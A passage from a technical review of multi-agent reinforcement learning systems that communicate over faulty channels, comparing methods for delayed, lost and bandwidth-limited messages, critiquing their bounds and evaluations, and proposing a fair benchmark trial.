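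Gao and colleagues removed parts of CDCMA in Cooperative Navigation, where eight agents must cover eight landmarks without seeing each other. Every removal lowered the reward at the hardest level. Removing the predicted observations lowered it most, and replacing the score-based weights with ordinary attention lowered it less, so in this test the content of the messages mattered more than how the receiver weighted them.

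In Predator Prey, performance improved as the prediction horizon H rose from zero to five steps, the longest possible delay, but fell when H was ten. The last five of those ten predictions are for steps beyond that delay, when no agent will be using the message. They are also the least accurate, because each prediction builds on the one before. If errors grew by 20% per step, they would be 2.5 times as large after five steps and 6.2 times as large after ten.

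The observation format makes long predictions worse in this task. Each predator's observation lists its three nearest prey in order of distance. If the second-nearest prey becomes the nearest, the two swap places, and a correct prediction of both movements counts as a large error. Such swaps are more likely when a prediction covers more steps.

### What the return bound guarantees

Gao and colleagues also prove a limit on how much return agent i can lose by acting on j's late messages instead of fresh ones:

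loss ≤ (2R / (1 − γ)) E[ Σₜ γᵗ √(Δₜ/2) ]

R is the largest possible absolute reward per step, γ is the discount factor, and Δₜ is the divergence between the receiver's action probabilities with the fresh and the late message. Δₜ is the same kind of divergence as the delay cost, but computed from the agent's actual policy. The proof adds up the loss from each step at which the late message changes the action probabilities. It assumes that every such change could lose as much as the whole remaining return, then applies Pinsker's inequality, by which two distributions with divergence Δ differ by at most √(Δ/2) in the probability of any event.

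Suppose that rewards lie between −1 and 1, γ is 0.9 and the divergence is always 0.02 nats. This is a small difference, such as that between choosing an action with probability 50% and with probability 60%. The square root is 0.1, the discounted sum is 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, and the factor in front is 20, so the bound is 20. But returns can only lie between −10 and 10, so no two policies can differ by more than 20 anyway. For a constant divergence, the bound rules something out only if

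Δ < 2(1 − γ)²

With the discount factors Gao and colleagues used, this limit is 0.0032 nats in Predator Prey (0.96) and 0.0002 nats in 1o_10b_vs_1r (0.99). For CDCMA, they measured average divergences of 0.02 to 0.09 in Predator Prey and 0.03 to 0.08 in 1o_10b_vs_1r. The comparison is rough because they replaced all of an agent's messages at once, while the bound concerns one sender. If the divergence is spread evenly across steps, the bound is at least 2.5 times the largest possible loss in Predator Prey and 12 times in 1o_10b_vs_1r. The bound would be tighter if the divergence were concentrated in a few steps.

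The example of A and B shows why the bound is so loose. With a delay of one step, B guesses wrongly 10% of the time and loses 0.1 points per step, or 1 point in total at γ = 0.9. The bound is infinite here because B is certain of its guess even when it is wrong. Even without Pinsker's inequality, the proof gives a limit of 20, because the proof allows for a wrong guess to ruin all later rewards, although B's guesses have no effect on the bit.

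The bound can still guide design, since it suggests building messages that lead to nearly the same actions as fresh ones. CDCMA had smaller measured divergences than the systems compared with it, and its divergences grew when Gao and colleagues removed the predicted observations. But a small divergence can also mean that an agent hardly uses its messages. An agent that ignores its messages or receives none has a divergence of zero, and steps without messages count towards the average. CDCMA requests messages from only some teammates, so part of its low divergence may come from receiving fewer messages.

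## Fitting the amount sent to the channel

Agents that predict, discount or wait for messages treat the loss rate as fixed. But agents that share a radio channel can lower it by sending less, because fewer messages collide. On this view, agents should learn when to send, what to send and how much.

Suppose A and three other agents each watch their own bit, which changes in 10% of steps, and share the eight-slot channel described earlier. If they all send their bits at every step, a third of the messages collide, and a receiver that repeats the last value it got is right 95.5% of the time. If each agent sends only when its bit has changed, the team sends a tenth as many messages and only 4% of them collide. The receiver is then right 96.4% of the time.

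### Taking turns

*Learning to Schedule Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Moon and colleagues, 2019) presents SchedNet, an early system of this kind in which only k agents may broadcast at each step. Every agent has one network that encodes its observation as a message, one that chooses its action, and one that computes a weight w for the importance of its observation. The Top(k) rule selects the k agents with the highest weights to send. Softmax(k) selects the senders at random, with an agent's probability of sending increasing with eʷ. Agents can apply these rules without a central controller by carrier sensing, in which each agent listens for a free channel before it sends.

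Gradients can't pass through the choice of senders, so a central critic estimates the return from the true state and all the weights. The critic's gradient shows each agent whether a higher weight would have raised the return.

In one test, four predators hunted a prey that moved at random. One predator saw the 5 × 5 cells around it and the others saw 3 × 3. With one sender per step, Top(1) did 43% better than round robin, in which agents take turns. In a sample of 25 steps, the predator with the wider view sent 14 times. Softmax(1) did only slightly better than round robin, perhaps because the agents' weights were too close together. The weights averaged 0.74 for the predator with the wider view and about 0.26 for the others, and at those values Softmax(1) would choose that predator only 35% of the time.

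In a second task, each of two agents had to reach a destination but could see only the other agent's situation. Top(1) did 32% better than round robin, and the agent whose partner had further to go sent 18 of 25 messages. A fixed timetable that gave the better-informed agent more turns might have achieved part of both gains.

SchedNet learns who should send but not how much the channel can carry. The designer sets k, and every scheduled message arrives.

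### Deciding when to transmit

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Practical Communication Strategies in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, let agents compete for the channel. An agent that wants to send waits for a random number of time slots and then listens. If the channel is free, it transmits with probability 0.3, and otherwise it waits again. A receiver can decode a message only if

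signal / (interference + noise) ≥ threshold,

and in the main test the threshold was 15 decibels, a factor of 32. Two agents that transmit at once from similar distances therefore destroy each other's messages. Obstacles weaken the signal too.

The LAUREL system treats sending a message as part of the agent's action, so the agent learns a value for every combination of a move and a choice of whether to send. Messages arrive one step later. This makes the channel part of the environment, and training doesn't have to pass gradients through it.

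Agents also observe the strength of the signals they receive. They can learn from this how strength falls with distance, which lets them predict whether a message would reach a teammate. An unexpectedly weak signal suggests an obstacle.

The number of messages that arrive varies, so the receiver passes each one through the same small network f and adds up the results, Σ f(mⱼ). A plain average is the same for the messages 1 and 3 as for 2 and 2, but if f squares each number, the sums differ (10 and 8).

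The main test had three predators on a 10 × 10 grid with one long obstacle, and each predator saw only its own cell. LAUREL needed 20.5 steps on average, compared with 25.6 for IC3Net, an earlier system whose agents also learn when to send. In the hardest setting, LAUREL needed 21.1 steps and IC3Net 32.8. The systems also differ in other ways, so message timing doesn't explain the whole gap. In a separate comparison, replacing LAUREL's new encoder with an average of the messages raised the number of steps from 18.7 to 21.2.

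The agents' learned behavior is better evidence for the view. They sent the most in the first few steps, when no agent knew where the others were, and when one of them had caught the prey. When Hu, Zhang and colleagues reduced the number of time slots, LAUREL's agents sent less often and learned only slightly more slowly. A team using TarMAC, whose agents sent at every step, needed many more steps to catch the prey.

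In another task, five lumberjacks had to find trees that each took two lumberjacks to fell. TarMAC did worse than a team without communication. With two trees, LAUREL did about as well as the team without communication, probably because two lumberjacks often met at the same tree by chance. With three trees, LAUREL did much better than that team.

### Choosing the length of a message

Weil and colleagues let each agent choose the length of its message at every step, with silence as length zero. On their channel, a longer message contains more information but, as described earlier, is more likely to collide. If four agents send messages of the same size over eight slots, the amount of useful content varies as follows:

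| Message size | Possible positions | Chance that a message survives | Useful slots per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | (7/8)³ = 0.67 | 4 × 1 × 0.67 = 2.7 |
| 2 | 4 | (3/4)³ = 0.42 | 4 × 2 × 0.42 = 3.4 |
| 4 | 2 | (1/2)³ = 0.125 | 4 × 4 × 0.125 = 2.0 |

When all four agents send messages of the same size, the channel carries the most useful slots at size 2. It would carry more, four useful slots, if one agent sent a message of size 4 and the other three sent nothing.

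Whether a short message gets through depends on what the other agents send. A message of size 1 gets through 67% of the time if the others also send size 1, but only 48% of the time if they choose at random among sizes 0, 1, 2 and 4. The best size for one agent therefore depends on the sizes the others choose.

A network called the size selector estimates the value of each size. Its target for agent i and size φ is

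Dᵢ(φ) = E[ (1/N)( Σⱼ Gʲₜ₊₁ − Rⁱₜ₊₁ ) | agent i sends size φ at step t ],

where N is the number of agents, Gʲₜ₊₁ is agent j's return from the next step onwards, and Rⁱₜ₊₁ is the sender's own next reward. The target starts one step late because the message can't affect any action before then. It leaves out the sender's next reward because the sender doesn't receive its own message. Averaging over the team makes an agent take account of the messages it destroys as well as those it delivers.

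The encoder has a separate output for each message size. Early in training the agents pick sizes mostly at random, so all the outputs are trained. The receiver pads short messages with zeros, adds a marker for their length and averages the messages. The agents learn what to put in the messages through the pseudo-gradient method described earlier.

### Reading a digit in four pieces

In the first test, each of four agents saw one quarter of a handwritten digit. The agents sent messages in the first step and named the digit in the second, earning 1 point if they were right and losing 1 if they were wrong.

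| Channel | Average return | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 0.63 | 82% |
| 4 slots | 0.80 | 90% |
| 8 slots | 0.83 | 92% |
| 32 slots | 0.88 | 94% |
| Unlimited | 0.94 | 97% |

With eight slots, the team kept 64% of the benefit of communication and did better than teams that always sent messages of size 1, 2 or 4. Only 2.6 slots per step carried useful content, though, fewer than the 3.4 expected at a constant size of 2. Since the agents didn't get more content through, they must have gained from choosing which messages to send.

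A separate experiment without collisions shows why the number of useful slots is a poor guide. With messages of size 1, the return rose from 0.63 with no senders to 0.77 with one, 0.84 with two and 0.86 with three. A fourth sender added nothing. At size 4, the return was 0.80 with one sender and 0.96 with four. Combining such figures with the odds of collision gives a rough estimate of the return when four agents always send over eight slots, which is 0.83 at sizes 1 and 2 and 0.72 at size 4. Size 2 gets more content through than size 1, but from fewer agents.

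The length of a message can carry information. Weil and colleagues tested a team that learned which message sizes to send but filled every message with zeros. It scored higher than a team that learned the content but picked sizes at random. A choice among four sizes can convey up to two bits. Avoiding collisions may also have helped, since only the team with zero-filled messages could learn to do so. But that team also did better than a team without messages, and only the sizes can explain that difference.

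Silence is an ambiguous signal on a channel with collisions, because the receiver gets the same input whether a teammate chose not to send a message or sent one that was lost.

### Why the method failed at the traffic junction

Choosing sizes worked less well in the traffic junction, where up to five cars shared 512 slots and could send 32 numbers, 128 numbers or nothing. The table shows averages over five training runs.

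| Message size | Episodes without a crash | Useful slots per step | Messages lost per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 32 | 87.4 ± 1.4% | 79 | 0.48 |
| Always 128 | 64.7 ± 1.2% | 176 | 1.54 |
| Learned | 82.8 ± 9.7% | 94 | 0.64 |
| Random | 63.2 ± 1.4% | 99 | 0.63 |
| Always 128, unlimited channel | 97.0 ± 1.8% | 392 | 0 |

A constant size of 32 worked best on the limited channel and kept 85% of the benefit of communication. Messages of size 128 got more than twice as much content through but kept only 52% of the benefit. About half of them were lost, and a car can't avoid another whose messages don't arrive. More detail about the remaining cars doesn't make up for this. Random sizes did badly, probably because the cars sent nothing a third of the time.

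Learned message sizes performed better than random ones but worse on average than a constant size of 32, and the results varied widely between runs. The average message size was 56 with a standard deviation of 36, so some runs probably settled on short messages and others on long ones.

One likely cause is the noise in the size selector's target, and Weil and colleagues suggest reducing its variance. In the digit task, the target depends on a single round of guesses right after the message. At the junction, it depends on everything that happens to all the cars until the end of a 20-step episode. Suppose a better message size lowers the chance of a later two-car crash from 20% to 18%. Such a crash subtracts 4 points from the target, so the better size raises the average target by 0.08, while individual targets have a standard deviation of 1.6. It would take about 3,200 tries of each size in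 similar situations to detect the difference reliably. The other cars also keep changing their message sizes, which changes which size is best.

The target also omits the sender's next reward. This is correct in the digit task, where that reward depends only on the sender's own guess. At the junction, however, a car that brakes because of a message may save the sender from a crash in the next step, and the target then includes only the other car's share of the benefit.

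Hu and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, address the same problem of credit with information about which messages arrived. Their system, CLOVER, builds on LAUREL. It differs from QMIX in that the joint value estimate depends on who received whose message. For two agents it could learn, for example,

Q_total = Q₂ + Q₁ if agent 2 received agent 1's message, and Q₂ if it did not.

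The weights can't be negative, so each agent can still pick its own best action without lowering the joint estimate. CLOVER learned faster and performed better than QMIX and TarMAC in the predator and lumberjack tasks, with larger gains in the harder versions.

Hu and Krishnamachari prove that CLOVER can represent joint estimates that QMIX can't, but the proof assumes that QMIX has no information about which messages arrived. If QMIX's state input included this information, QMIX could represent the example above too. The result therefore shows the value of the information rather than of CLOVER's network.

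### The information bottleneck

Agents can also send less by making each message more compact. The information bottleneck is a way of training them to do so. It charges a price for information, so that a message keeps only what improves the team's return:

maximise J − β I(m; x),

where J is the expected return, I(m; x) is the measure of signalling introduced earlier, and β is the price. In practice, researchers usually replace I with an upper bound. The sender's network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each number in the message, and the agent sends

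z = μ + σε,

where ε is random noise from a standard normal distribution. The penalty for each number is the divergence from pure noise,

D_KL = ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

If μ = 0 and σ = 1, the penalty is zero and the number carries no information. Suppose A signals its bit with μ = 1 or μ = −1. With σ = 1, the penalty is 0.5 and the sign is wrong 16% of the time. With σ = 0.5, the penalty rises to 0.82 and the error rate falls to 2%. A learns to send the clearer signal only if the extra accuracy is worth more than β × 0.32.

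Research on this approach continues. For example, *Bandwidth-constrained Variational Message Encoding for Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Duan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) applies variational encoding to teams with limited bandwidth.

### Putting the important part first

A compact message may still be too long for a link whose bandwidth varies. *Attention-based Hierarchical Variational Information Bottleneck for Robust Multi-Agent Communication under Variable Bandwidth* (Vindbjerg, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies links that deliver only the first k of a message's 32 numbers and replace the rest with zeros. Nothing in an ordinary encoder's training makes it put the most useful numbers first.

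Their system, AH-VIB, adds two features to the bottleneck. First, it generates the numbers one at a time, and each can depend on those before it but not on those after it. Second, it penalises the sender if cutting the message short lowers the team's expected return. If Q_full is the critic's estimate with the whole message and Q_k the estimate with the first k numbers, the penalty is

max(0, Q_full − Q_k),

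averaged over random values of k. If the critic predicts a return of 10 with the whole message and 7 with the first eight numbers, the penalty is 3. Training holds Q_full fixed in this term, so the sender can't reduce the penalty by making the whole message worse.

In the test, three robots with narrow fields of view had to inspect objects on a 50 × 50 grid. With only the first quarter of each message, AH-VIB scored −0.2 on average, compared with −6.2 for a team with an ordinary bottleneck. But that team scored −7.3 with complete messages, so shortening the messages did not cause its low score. CommNet had the best average with complete messages, −0.1, slightly above AH-VIB's −0.4.

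The scores are also a poor measure of how well the robots inspected the objects. The rewards for new discoveries add up to at most about 1 point per episode, while the team loses 0.5 points per step for every pair of robots that gets too close. An average of −6 must therefore come mainly from robots crowding together. AH-VIB avoided crowding more reliably, and with a quarter of the message its returns had a standard deviation of 0.5, compared with 21.6 for the ordinary bottleneck. Vindbjerg and colleagues didn't test the penalty without the one-at-a-time encoder, so it is unclear whether the ordering requires both.

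### Compressing a finished message

Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning*, compress messages with the discrete cosine transform, a standard tool for compressing images. It turns a message x of C numbers into C coefficients:

X(k) = 2 Σ x(n) cos( π(2n + 1)k / 2C ), summed over n from 0 to C − 1

The first coefficient reflects the average, and later ones reflect faster changes along the message. The sender sends only some of the coefficients, and the receiver reverses the transform to get an approximation of the message. If the message is (1, 2, 3, 4) and the sender sends the first two coefficients, the receiver reconstructs (1.0, 1.9, 3.1, 4.0). If the same numbers are in the order (4, 1, 3, 2), it reconstructs (3.0, 2.7, 2.3, 2.0).

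The transform suits images because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, but neighbouring numbers in a learned message may not be similar unless the agents learn to make them so. Dropping coefficients amounts to a fixed linear bottleneck, so an encoder that produced fewer numbers could do the same job. The practical advantage of the transform is that engineers can change the amount of compression without resizing the agents' networks.

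In MARC, each agent sends ten numbers. An extra training loss rewards messages that help predict the agents' next observations. Pina and colleagues found that performance fell as they compressed the messages more, but the agents could still learn the tasks. In one task, a team with compressed messages still did much better than a team without messages. The channel is "lossy" only in the sense that compression discards detail, since every message arrives.

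### Small messages without small policies

Experiments with shorter messages can overstate how much a team needs long ones. In many systems, an agent uses the same vector to choose its action and as its message, so shortening the message also leaves the agent less room to represent its own situation. SLIM, the system in *Decoupling Communication from Policy* (Canesse, Goupil and colleagues, 2026), instead gives a large vector directly to the agent's own policy and uses a second network to compress that vector into a small message for the other agents. The receiver combines messages using attention, and in some tasks it also keeps all earlier messages.

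To compare systems fairly, they limit each agent's communication per step to

σ × k × d ≤ β,

where σ is the share of the team it sends to, k is the number of rounds of messages, d is the number of values in each message, and β is the budget. With β = 8, an agent can send eight numbers to everyone once, or eight numbers to half the team twice.

With a budget of 64 numbers per step, SLIM matched or beat the four systems it was compared with. On the easy traffic junction, it avoided crashes in 99.3% of episodes, against 85.8% for the next best system. As the budget shrank to one number per step, most of the other systems got much worse, while SLIM stayed close to its best results, with a small drop at the junction. This suggests that part of the decline in earlier systems came from weakened policies rather than missing information.

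The budget counts numbers rather than bits, though, and one precise number can hold a lot of information. A car's position on a 14 × 14 grid needs only eight bits, a quarter of an ordinary 32-bit number. The budget also leaves out the header that comes with every packet. If the header takes 40 bytes, cutting a message from 64 such numbers to one makes the packet only about seven times smaller. Collisions aren't counted either, so the budget gives an agent no reason to prefer silence to a short message.

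### What compression takes away

The main objection to sending less is that repetition protects against loss. The four agents in the opening example did slightly better by sending only changes, because most of their losses came from collisions. Suppose instead that only A uses the link and 20% of its messages are lost for other reasons, such as an obstacle. If A sends only changes, B's score drops from 0.976 to 0.83, because a lost message leaves B with the wrong value until the bit changes again.

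Compressing each message may do similar harm, depending on how the link fails. A car that sends a single number lacks the overlap that probably protected CommNet's cars when the channel deleted parts of their messages. But that overlap doesn't help if the link drops whole packets, and shorter packets can be safer. On a link that flips 10% of bits, a four-bit packet passes its error check 66% of the time, compared with 43% for the earlier example's eight-bit packet. The saved space can also hold an error-correcting code.

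The tests of AH-VIB, MARC and SLIM included no packet loss, so they can't show how much protection against it compression removed. Removing the overlap between agents' messages could also reduce that protection. In the digit task, a fourth sender of size 1 added nothing on a perfect link, and a team that learned on such a link might well stop it from sending. On a link that loses messages for other reasons, the fourth message could replace one that was lost.

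An agent can send changes and also repeat itself occasionally. TMC's senders, for example, transmit again after a fixed number of steps even if nothing has changed. Suppose A sends every change and also repeats its bit in a random fifth of the other steps. On the private link that loses 20% of messages, B's score rises from 0.83 to 0.92, with 28% of the traffic of constant sending. If all four agents on the shared channel did the same, the extra messages would cause more collisions but also correct more errors, and the score would stay at 0.96.

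## Which approach works best, and on channels it was not trained for

Engineers rarely know exactly how a link will fail, so a remedy also has to work on channels that differ from the one used in training. One way to measure this is to compare a team moved to a new channel with a team trained on that channel. The drop in score from the old channel to the new one is a worse measure, because the new channel may simply be harder.

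In the earlier case, A's bit is 1 in 90% of steps and a lost message reaches B as 0. If B trains at a loss rate of 0.05, it learns to follow whatever it receives and scores 0.955. At a loss rate of 0.5, the same rule scores 0.55, whereas a receiver trained at that rate would always guess 1 and score 0.90. The harder channel therefore accounts for 0.055 of the 0.405 drop, and training on the wrong channel accounts for the other 0.35.

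### Training on the test channel

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* compared training on generic message loss, where each message is dropped at random with probability 0.2, with training on the distance-based message loss used in the test. Both versions used the study's extra reward terms.

| Task | Loss with distance | Trained on random loss | Trained on the test channel |
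|---|---|---|---|
| Simple_Spread | Light | −128.7 | −119.0 |
| Simple_Spread | Medium | −127.6 | −98.0 |
| Simple_Spread | Heavy | −128.0 | −107.0 |
| Simple_Reference | Light | 75.5 | 84.2 |
| Simple_Reference | Medium | 73.8 | 107.5 |
| Simple_Reference | Heavy | 62.1 | 80.2 |

Matched training did better in all six cases. The gain of 29.6 points in Simple_Spread under medium loss is about eight times its standard error over episodes, while the gain in Simple_Reference under light loss is smaller than its standard error.

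One possible reason is that when loss depends on distance, an agent can infer from silence how far away a teammate is likely to be. If a teammate is near half the time, and the channel loses 10% of messages from nearby teammates and 90% from distant ones, an agent that hears nothing can be 90% sure that the teammate is far away. When loss in training is random, silence is unrelated to distance, so the agent learns to infer nothing from it.

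But matching can't be the whole explanation. A perfect link should allow at least as high a score as a lossy one, since senders could include their positions in their messages. Yet the matched team scored −98.0 under medium loss, while the best team on a perfect link scored only −129.4. Matched teams also did better under medium loss than under light loss in both tasks. The study trained each team only once, so luck in training may account for much of the gain. It also didn't test the matched teams on other channels, which would have shown what they gave up by specialising.

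Training with generic message dropout does not always prepare agents for other kinds of loss. In Simple_Adversary, a team trained with a dropout rate of 0.2 scored −6.8 on a perfect link and −27.3 under heavy distance-based loss. A team trained at 0.8 scored −6.7 and −6.8. The higher rate prepared the agents to act when almost no messages arrived, but training at 0.8 also prevented a team of nine predators from learning to hunt well, even on a perfect link.

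### Moving a predictor to a new channel

Hu and colleagues trained three copies of Herald for the corridor scenario, at loss rates of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, and tested each at rates from 0.6 to 0.975. An agent hears from at least one of its five teammates in 92% of steps at a loss rate of 0.6, but in only 12% at 0.975. As the loss rate rose, the win rates of all three copies fell much more slowly than those of teams that reused the last message or left missing ones out. They also stayed above the win rate with the MATCH predictor, which was trained at 0.9. The three copies had similar win rates, so training at a different loss rate from the one used in testing did little harm.

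The same three copies also worked on a bursty channel, and Hu and colleagues conclude from this that Herald had learned how the team behaves rather than the statistics of one kind of loss. But the bursts were mild, lengthening the mean gap between messages from 10 steps to 14.3 at an average loss rate of 0.9. Independent loss at a rate of 0.93, which is within the range already tested, produces the same mean gap. Even in training at a rate of 0.9, 23% of gaps last longer than 14 steps. Loss that depends on distance would be a harder test, because the predictor would have received the fewest messages from the teammates it most often had to predict.

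The tests also leave out the loss rates of 5–30% that Bansal and Gangwani consider typical between robots. Herald's advantage over simpler methods at these rates is therefore unknown.

Herald's verifier, which screens out false messages, also transferred. It was trained with attackers replacing 10–50% of the messages on a link, and it still helped when they replaced a larger share or took over whole agents. However, each verifier was tested only against the type of attack it had trained on.

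Santos and colleagues varied the pattern of message loss but kept the average loss rate at 50%. In their main tests, every link had the same loss rate throughout an episode. In two further tests, each direction of each link had its own rate, which was fixed for the episode in one test and redrawn every five steps in the other. In SpreadXY-4 with the learning algorithm MAPPO, MARO's return was −827 in the main test, and −824 and −813 in the other two. The message dropout team's return also changed little, at −1150, −1161 and −1137. These results show that neither method depends on links having equal loss rates, but not how either copes with a harsher channel.

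### Longer delays than in training

Gao and colleagues trained teams on Cooperative Navigation with the easiest delays and tested them with the hardest. Between the two conditions, the average delay rises from 1.6 to 4.0 steps, and the share of messages that take four or five steps rises from under 1% to 76%. The last column shows results for teams trained with the hardest delays.

| System | Easiest delays in training and test | Easiest in training, hardest in test | Hardest in training and test |
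|---|---|---|---|
| CDCMA | −1.70 | −1.93 | −1.89 |
| TGCNet | −2.08 | −2.65 | −2.56 |
| T2MAC | −2.23 | −2.74 | −2.53 |
| DACOM | −3.16 | −3.29 | −3.00 |
| CoDe | −3.11 | −4.02 | −4.42 |

CDCMA lost 0.23 points, but only 0.04 of this came from training on the wrong delays. TGCNet lost 0.57 points, of which 0.09 had the same cause. Most of the loss in this task therefore came from the difficulty of long delays rather than a lack of training on them.

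CoDe lost the most, 0.91 points, but it did even worse when trained on the hardest delays. Its four training runs on those delays had a standard deviation of 2.75. Three runs at about −3.05 and one at −8.5 would produce this average and spread, so a single failed run may explain the poor result. DACOM lost only 0.13 points, less than CDCMA, but it had the lowest score to begin with, and delays do little harm to a team that benefits little from its messages.

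The transfer was also easier for CDCMA than the change in delays suggests, because no delay exceeded five steps at any level and CDCMA's senders predicted five steps ahead even when trained on the easiest delays. The designers therefore had to know the longest possible delay in advance. Gao and colleagues did not test longer delays and leave packet loss and limited bandwidth to future work.

### Retraining the team or adding a repair

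The most direct evidence on whether the whole team must train on failures comes from Santos and colleagues. MARO's policies train only on complete observations, so its predictor has to compensate for failures the team never experienced in training. They also tested dropout without a predictor, and dropout combined with the predictor. The table shows average returns in the four cases where they highlight the combined version, with loss rates drawn at random between 0 and 1. IQL is another learning algorithm, and the dropout teams without a predictor received flags for missing observations.

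| Task and algorithm | Neither | Predictor only | Dropout only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level-based foraging, IQL | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Level-based foraging, QMIX | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| HearSee, MAPPO | −82.2 | −31.4 | −30.9 | −28.7 |
| SpreadXY-2, MAPPO | −221.5 | −161.2 | −163.5 | −159.6 |

In HearSee and SpreadXY-2, the predictor alone and training on failures (dropout) alone each recovered nearly all of what the two achieved together. In foraging, the predictor recovered only about half, and training on failures was clearly better. In SpreadXY-4, the predictor was clearly better. A predictor added later can therefore replace training on failures in some tasks, but not in all.

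In the earlier scout example, a later repair must fail. Each of the two routes is equally likely to be the better one, so no predictor can recover a lost report. At a loss rate of two-thirds, the teammates do best by ignoring the scout and always going left, which requires a change of policy.

### How fair the comparisons are

Each of the five studies compared in this section introduces a new system and ranks it first overall. The studies adapted the competing systems to new tasks or channels, removing important parts from some of them.

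Gao and colleagues ran DACOM without TimeNet, the network that learns how long to wait. The scores listed under DACOM therefore measure the rest of its architecture on a problem it was not designed for.

Gao and colleagues also had to write their own version of CoDe. On the StarCraft map 1o_10b_vs_1r, the original won 62.1% of battles at a mean delay of three steps. The new version won 24.2% with delays centred on three steps, even though it received each message's age, which CDCMA did not. The two studies may differ in training and in the exact delays, but this 38-point gap is larger than most of the differences between systems that such tables are used to compare.

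On another map, MMM2, the new version of CoDe won 3.1% of battles without delay and 14.1% with the longest delays. DACOM won 6.3% without delay. Neither team had learned to win on this map, so their scores don't show how well they handle delay. Gao and colleagues ran the systems that had official code with their original settings, without further tuning.

Hu and colleagues fitted MARO and MATCH to a frozen team and say that both would normally require training the whole team on the failing channel. This is wrong for MARO, whose policies never train on failures, so a frozen team is closer to MARO's design than they suggest. A bigger problem is that MARO's normal distribution, which suits positions and velocities, poorly describes the unordered values in the messages of Herald's test team.

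When Seraj and colleagues reran an earlier version of their own system from its public code, the results did not fully match those in the original paper. They suspect that details left out of that paper explain the difference.

### What the error bars cover

A team's score varies with the episodes used for testing and with the training run, since the same method can produce a good team once and a bad one the next time. Published error figures cover different parts of this variation:

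| Study | Training runs per result | Test episodes per run | Error figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 1 | 1,000 | 95% interval over episodes |
| *Communication-Constrained Priors* | 1 | 100 | Standard deviation over episodes |
| Santos and colleagues | 3 | 100 | 95% bootstrap interval |
| Gao and colleagues | 4 | 32 | Standard deviation over training runs |

Testing a trained team in 1,000 battles measures its win rate to within about three points, but doesn't show how much the win rate would differ if the team were trained again. The difference can be large. On 1o_10b_vs_1r with the easiest delays, T2MAC's four runs averaged 33.6% with a standard deviation of 39 points. If Gao and colleagues had trained T2MAC only once, 1,000 test battles could have given them a precise estimate that was close to zero or well above 70%.

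The intervals that Hu and colleagues report therefore support conclusions only about the five teams they trained. For those teams, the design is strong. Every method was tested on the same 1,000 battles with the same random seeds for the channel, so chance affects the differences between methods less than the separate intervals suggest.

The figures from Gao and colleagues do include differences between training runs, but they come from only four runs. In 1o_2r_vs_4r with the hardest delays, CDCMA led TGCNet by 14 points, with a 95% interval from about −3 to 31. This interval is itself doubtful because their table lists the same standard deviations for TGCNet and CoDe at all four levels of difficulty on this map (14.29, 7.65, 9.33 and 6.93), which is probably a copying error. The 29-point lead in 1o_10b_vs_1r is more certain, with an interval from about 13 to 44.

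With only 32 battles per run, some of the spread between runs is due to chance. At a win rate of 73%, chance alone produces a standard deviation of 7.8 points. CDCMA's four runs had a standard deviation of 5.4 points at that win rate, so there is no sign here that some training runs were better than others.

Santos and colleagues calculate their intervals with the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the results and recomputes the average. If they drew from the averages of the three training runs, all three draws would be the lowest run in 1 of 27 samples, or 3.7%. This is more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval leaves out at each end, so the interval would stretch from the worst run to the best. That range contains a method's median result only 75% of the time.

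### Robots, recorded links and combined faults

Nearly all the results so far come from simulated agents on simulated channels. Seraj and colleagues also ran a trained team on the Robotarium, a collection of small robots that researchers can control remotely. Two robots with sensors searched for a spreading fire, and a third without sensors had to put it out. One of the searchers found the fire and alerted the other two robots, which moved towards the fire. The third robot extinguished it while the searchers looked for new outbreaks. Seraj and colleagues present this single run as a demonstration that real robots can carry out the learned plan, but they tested noise only in simulation.

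The TMC system is more closely tied to real links, since its model of packet loss was fitted to measurements on a busy Wi-Fi network. But those measurements used two stationary computers, whereas a robot's distance from the others and the obstacles between them change as it moves.

Some simulations combine several faults. Simões and colleagues tested loss, noise and jumbled messages together. Seraj and colleagues combined flipped bits with a limit of 16 bits per message. The radio channel used to test LAUREL comes close to combining all the faults, with losses from obstacles and interference, a limited number of time slots, and a delay of one step.

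Combinations of faults matter because a remedy for one can make another worse. On the shared channel described earlier, four agents that each send one short message over eight slots get 67% of their messages through. If each agent sends two copies, each in a random slot, at least one copy gets through only 63% of the time, because the extra traffic causes more collisions, including some between an agent's own copies. But if obstacles also randomly block half of the copies that avoid a collision, sending two copies works better than sending one, with 35% of messages getting through instead of 33%. Testing collisions and obstacles separately would not show at what point repeating messages starts to help.

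### A trial that could decide between the approaches

A fair trial would start with tasks in which messages matter, since researchers can't show that a remedy works on the standard tasks that Santos and colleagues left out. For each candidate task, researchers would train one set of teams without messages, as a floor, and another on perfect links, as a ceiling. They would keep only tasks with a gap of at least 20 percentage points between the two, or a similarly clear gap in reward. Three tasks with different demands would be enough to begin with: corridor, where agents have to hold a line together; SpreadXY-4, where positions change smoothly; and one in which a scout's reports are impossible to predict.

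All teams would use the same learning algorithm, limit on bits per step and tuning effort. To find out whether a repair is enough, researchers would train policies on perfect links, on random loss at widely varying rates, and on the test channel. They would run each policy with and without a predictor, and always flag missing messages. Other teams would use the remaining approaches: a standard error-correcting code with retransmission, signals learned together with actions, correction for message age, and senders that transmit only when something has changed. The code and its retransmissions would have to fit within the same bit limit and decision time as the learned signals.

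Every trained team would then run on every channel, including those it had never met:

| Channel | Settings | What it would test |
|---|---|---|
| Independent loss | 5%, 20%, 60% and 90% | Ordinary and extreme conditions |
| Bursty loss | 20% on average, with bad spells of 5 or 20 steps | Long gaps at a moderate loss rate |
| Loss with distance | Light and heavy | Silence that carries information |
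| Delay | Up to 5 steps in training, up to 10 in the test | Delays beyond the planned maximum |
| Flipped bits | 1%, 5% and 10% | Learned signals against standard codes |
| Shared slots | More agents than the channel can serve | Sending less |
| Recorded link | Losses and delays logged on moving robots | Several real faults at once |

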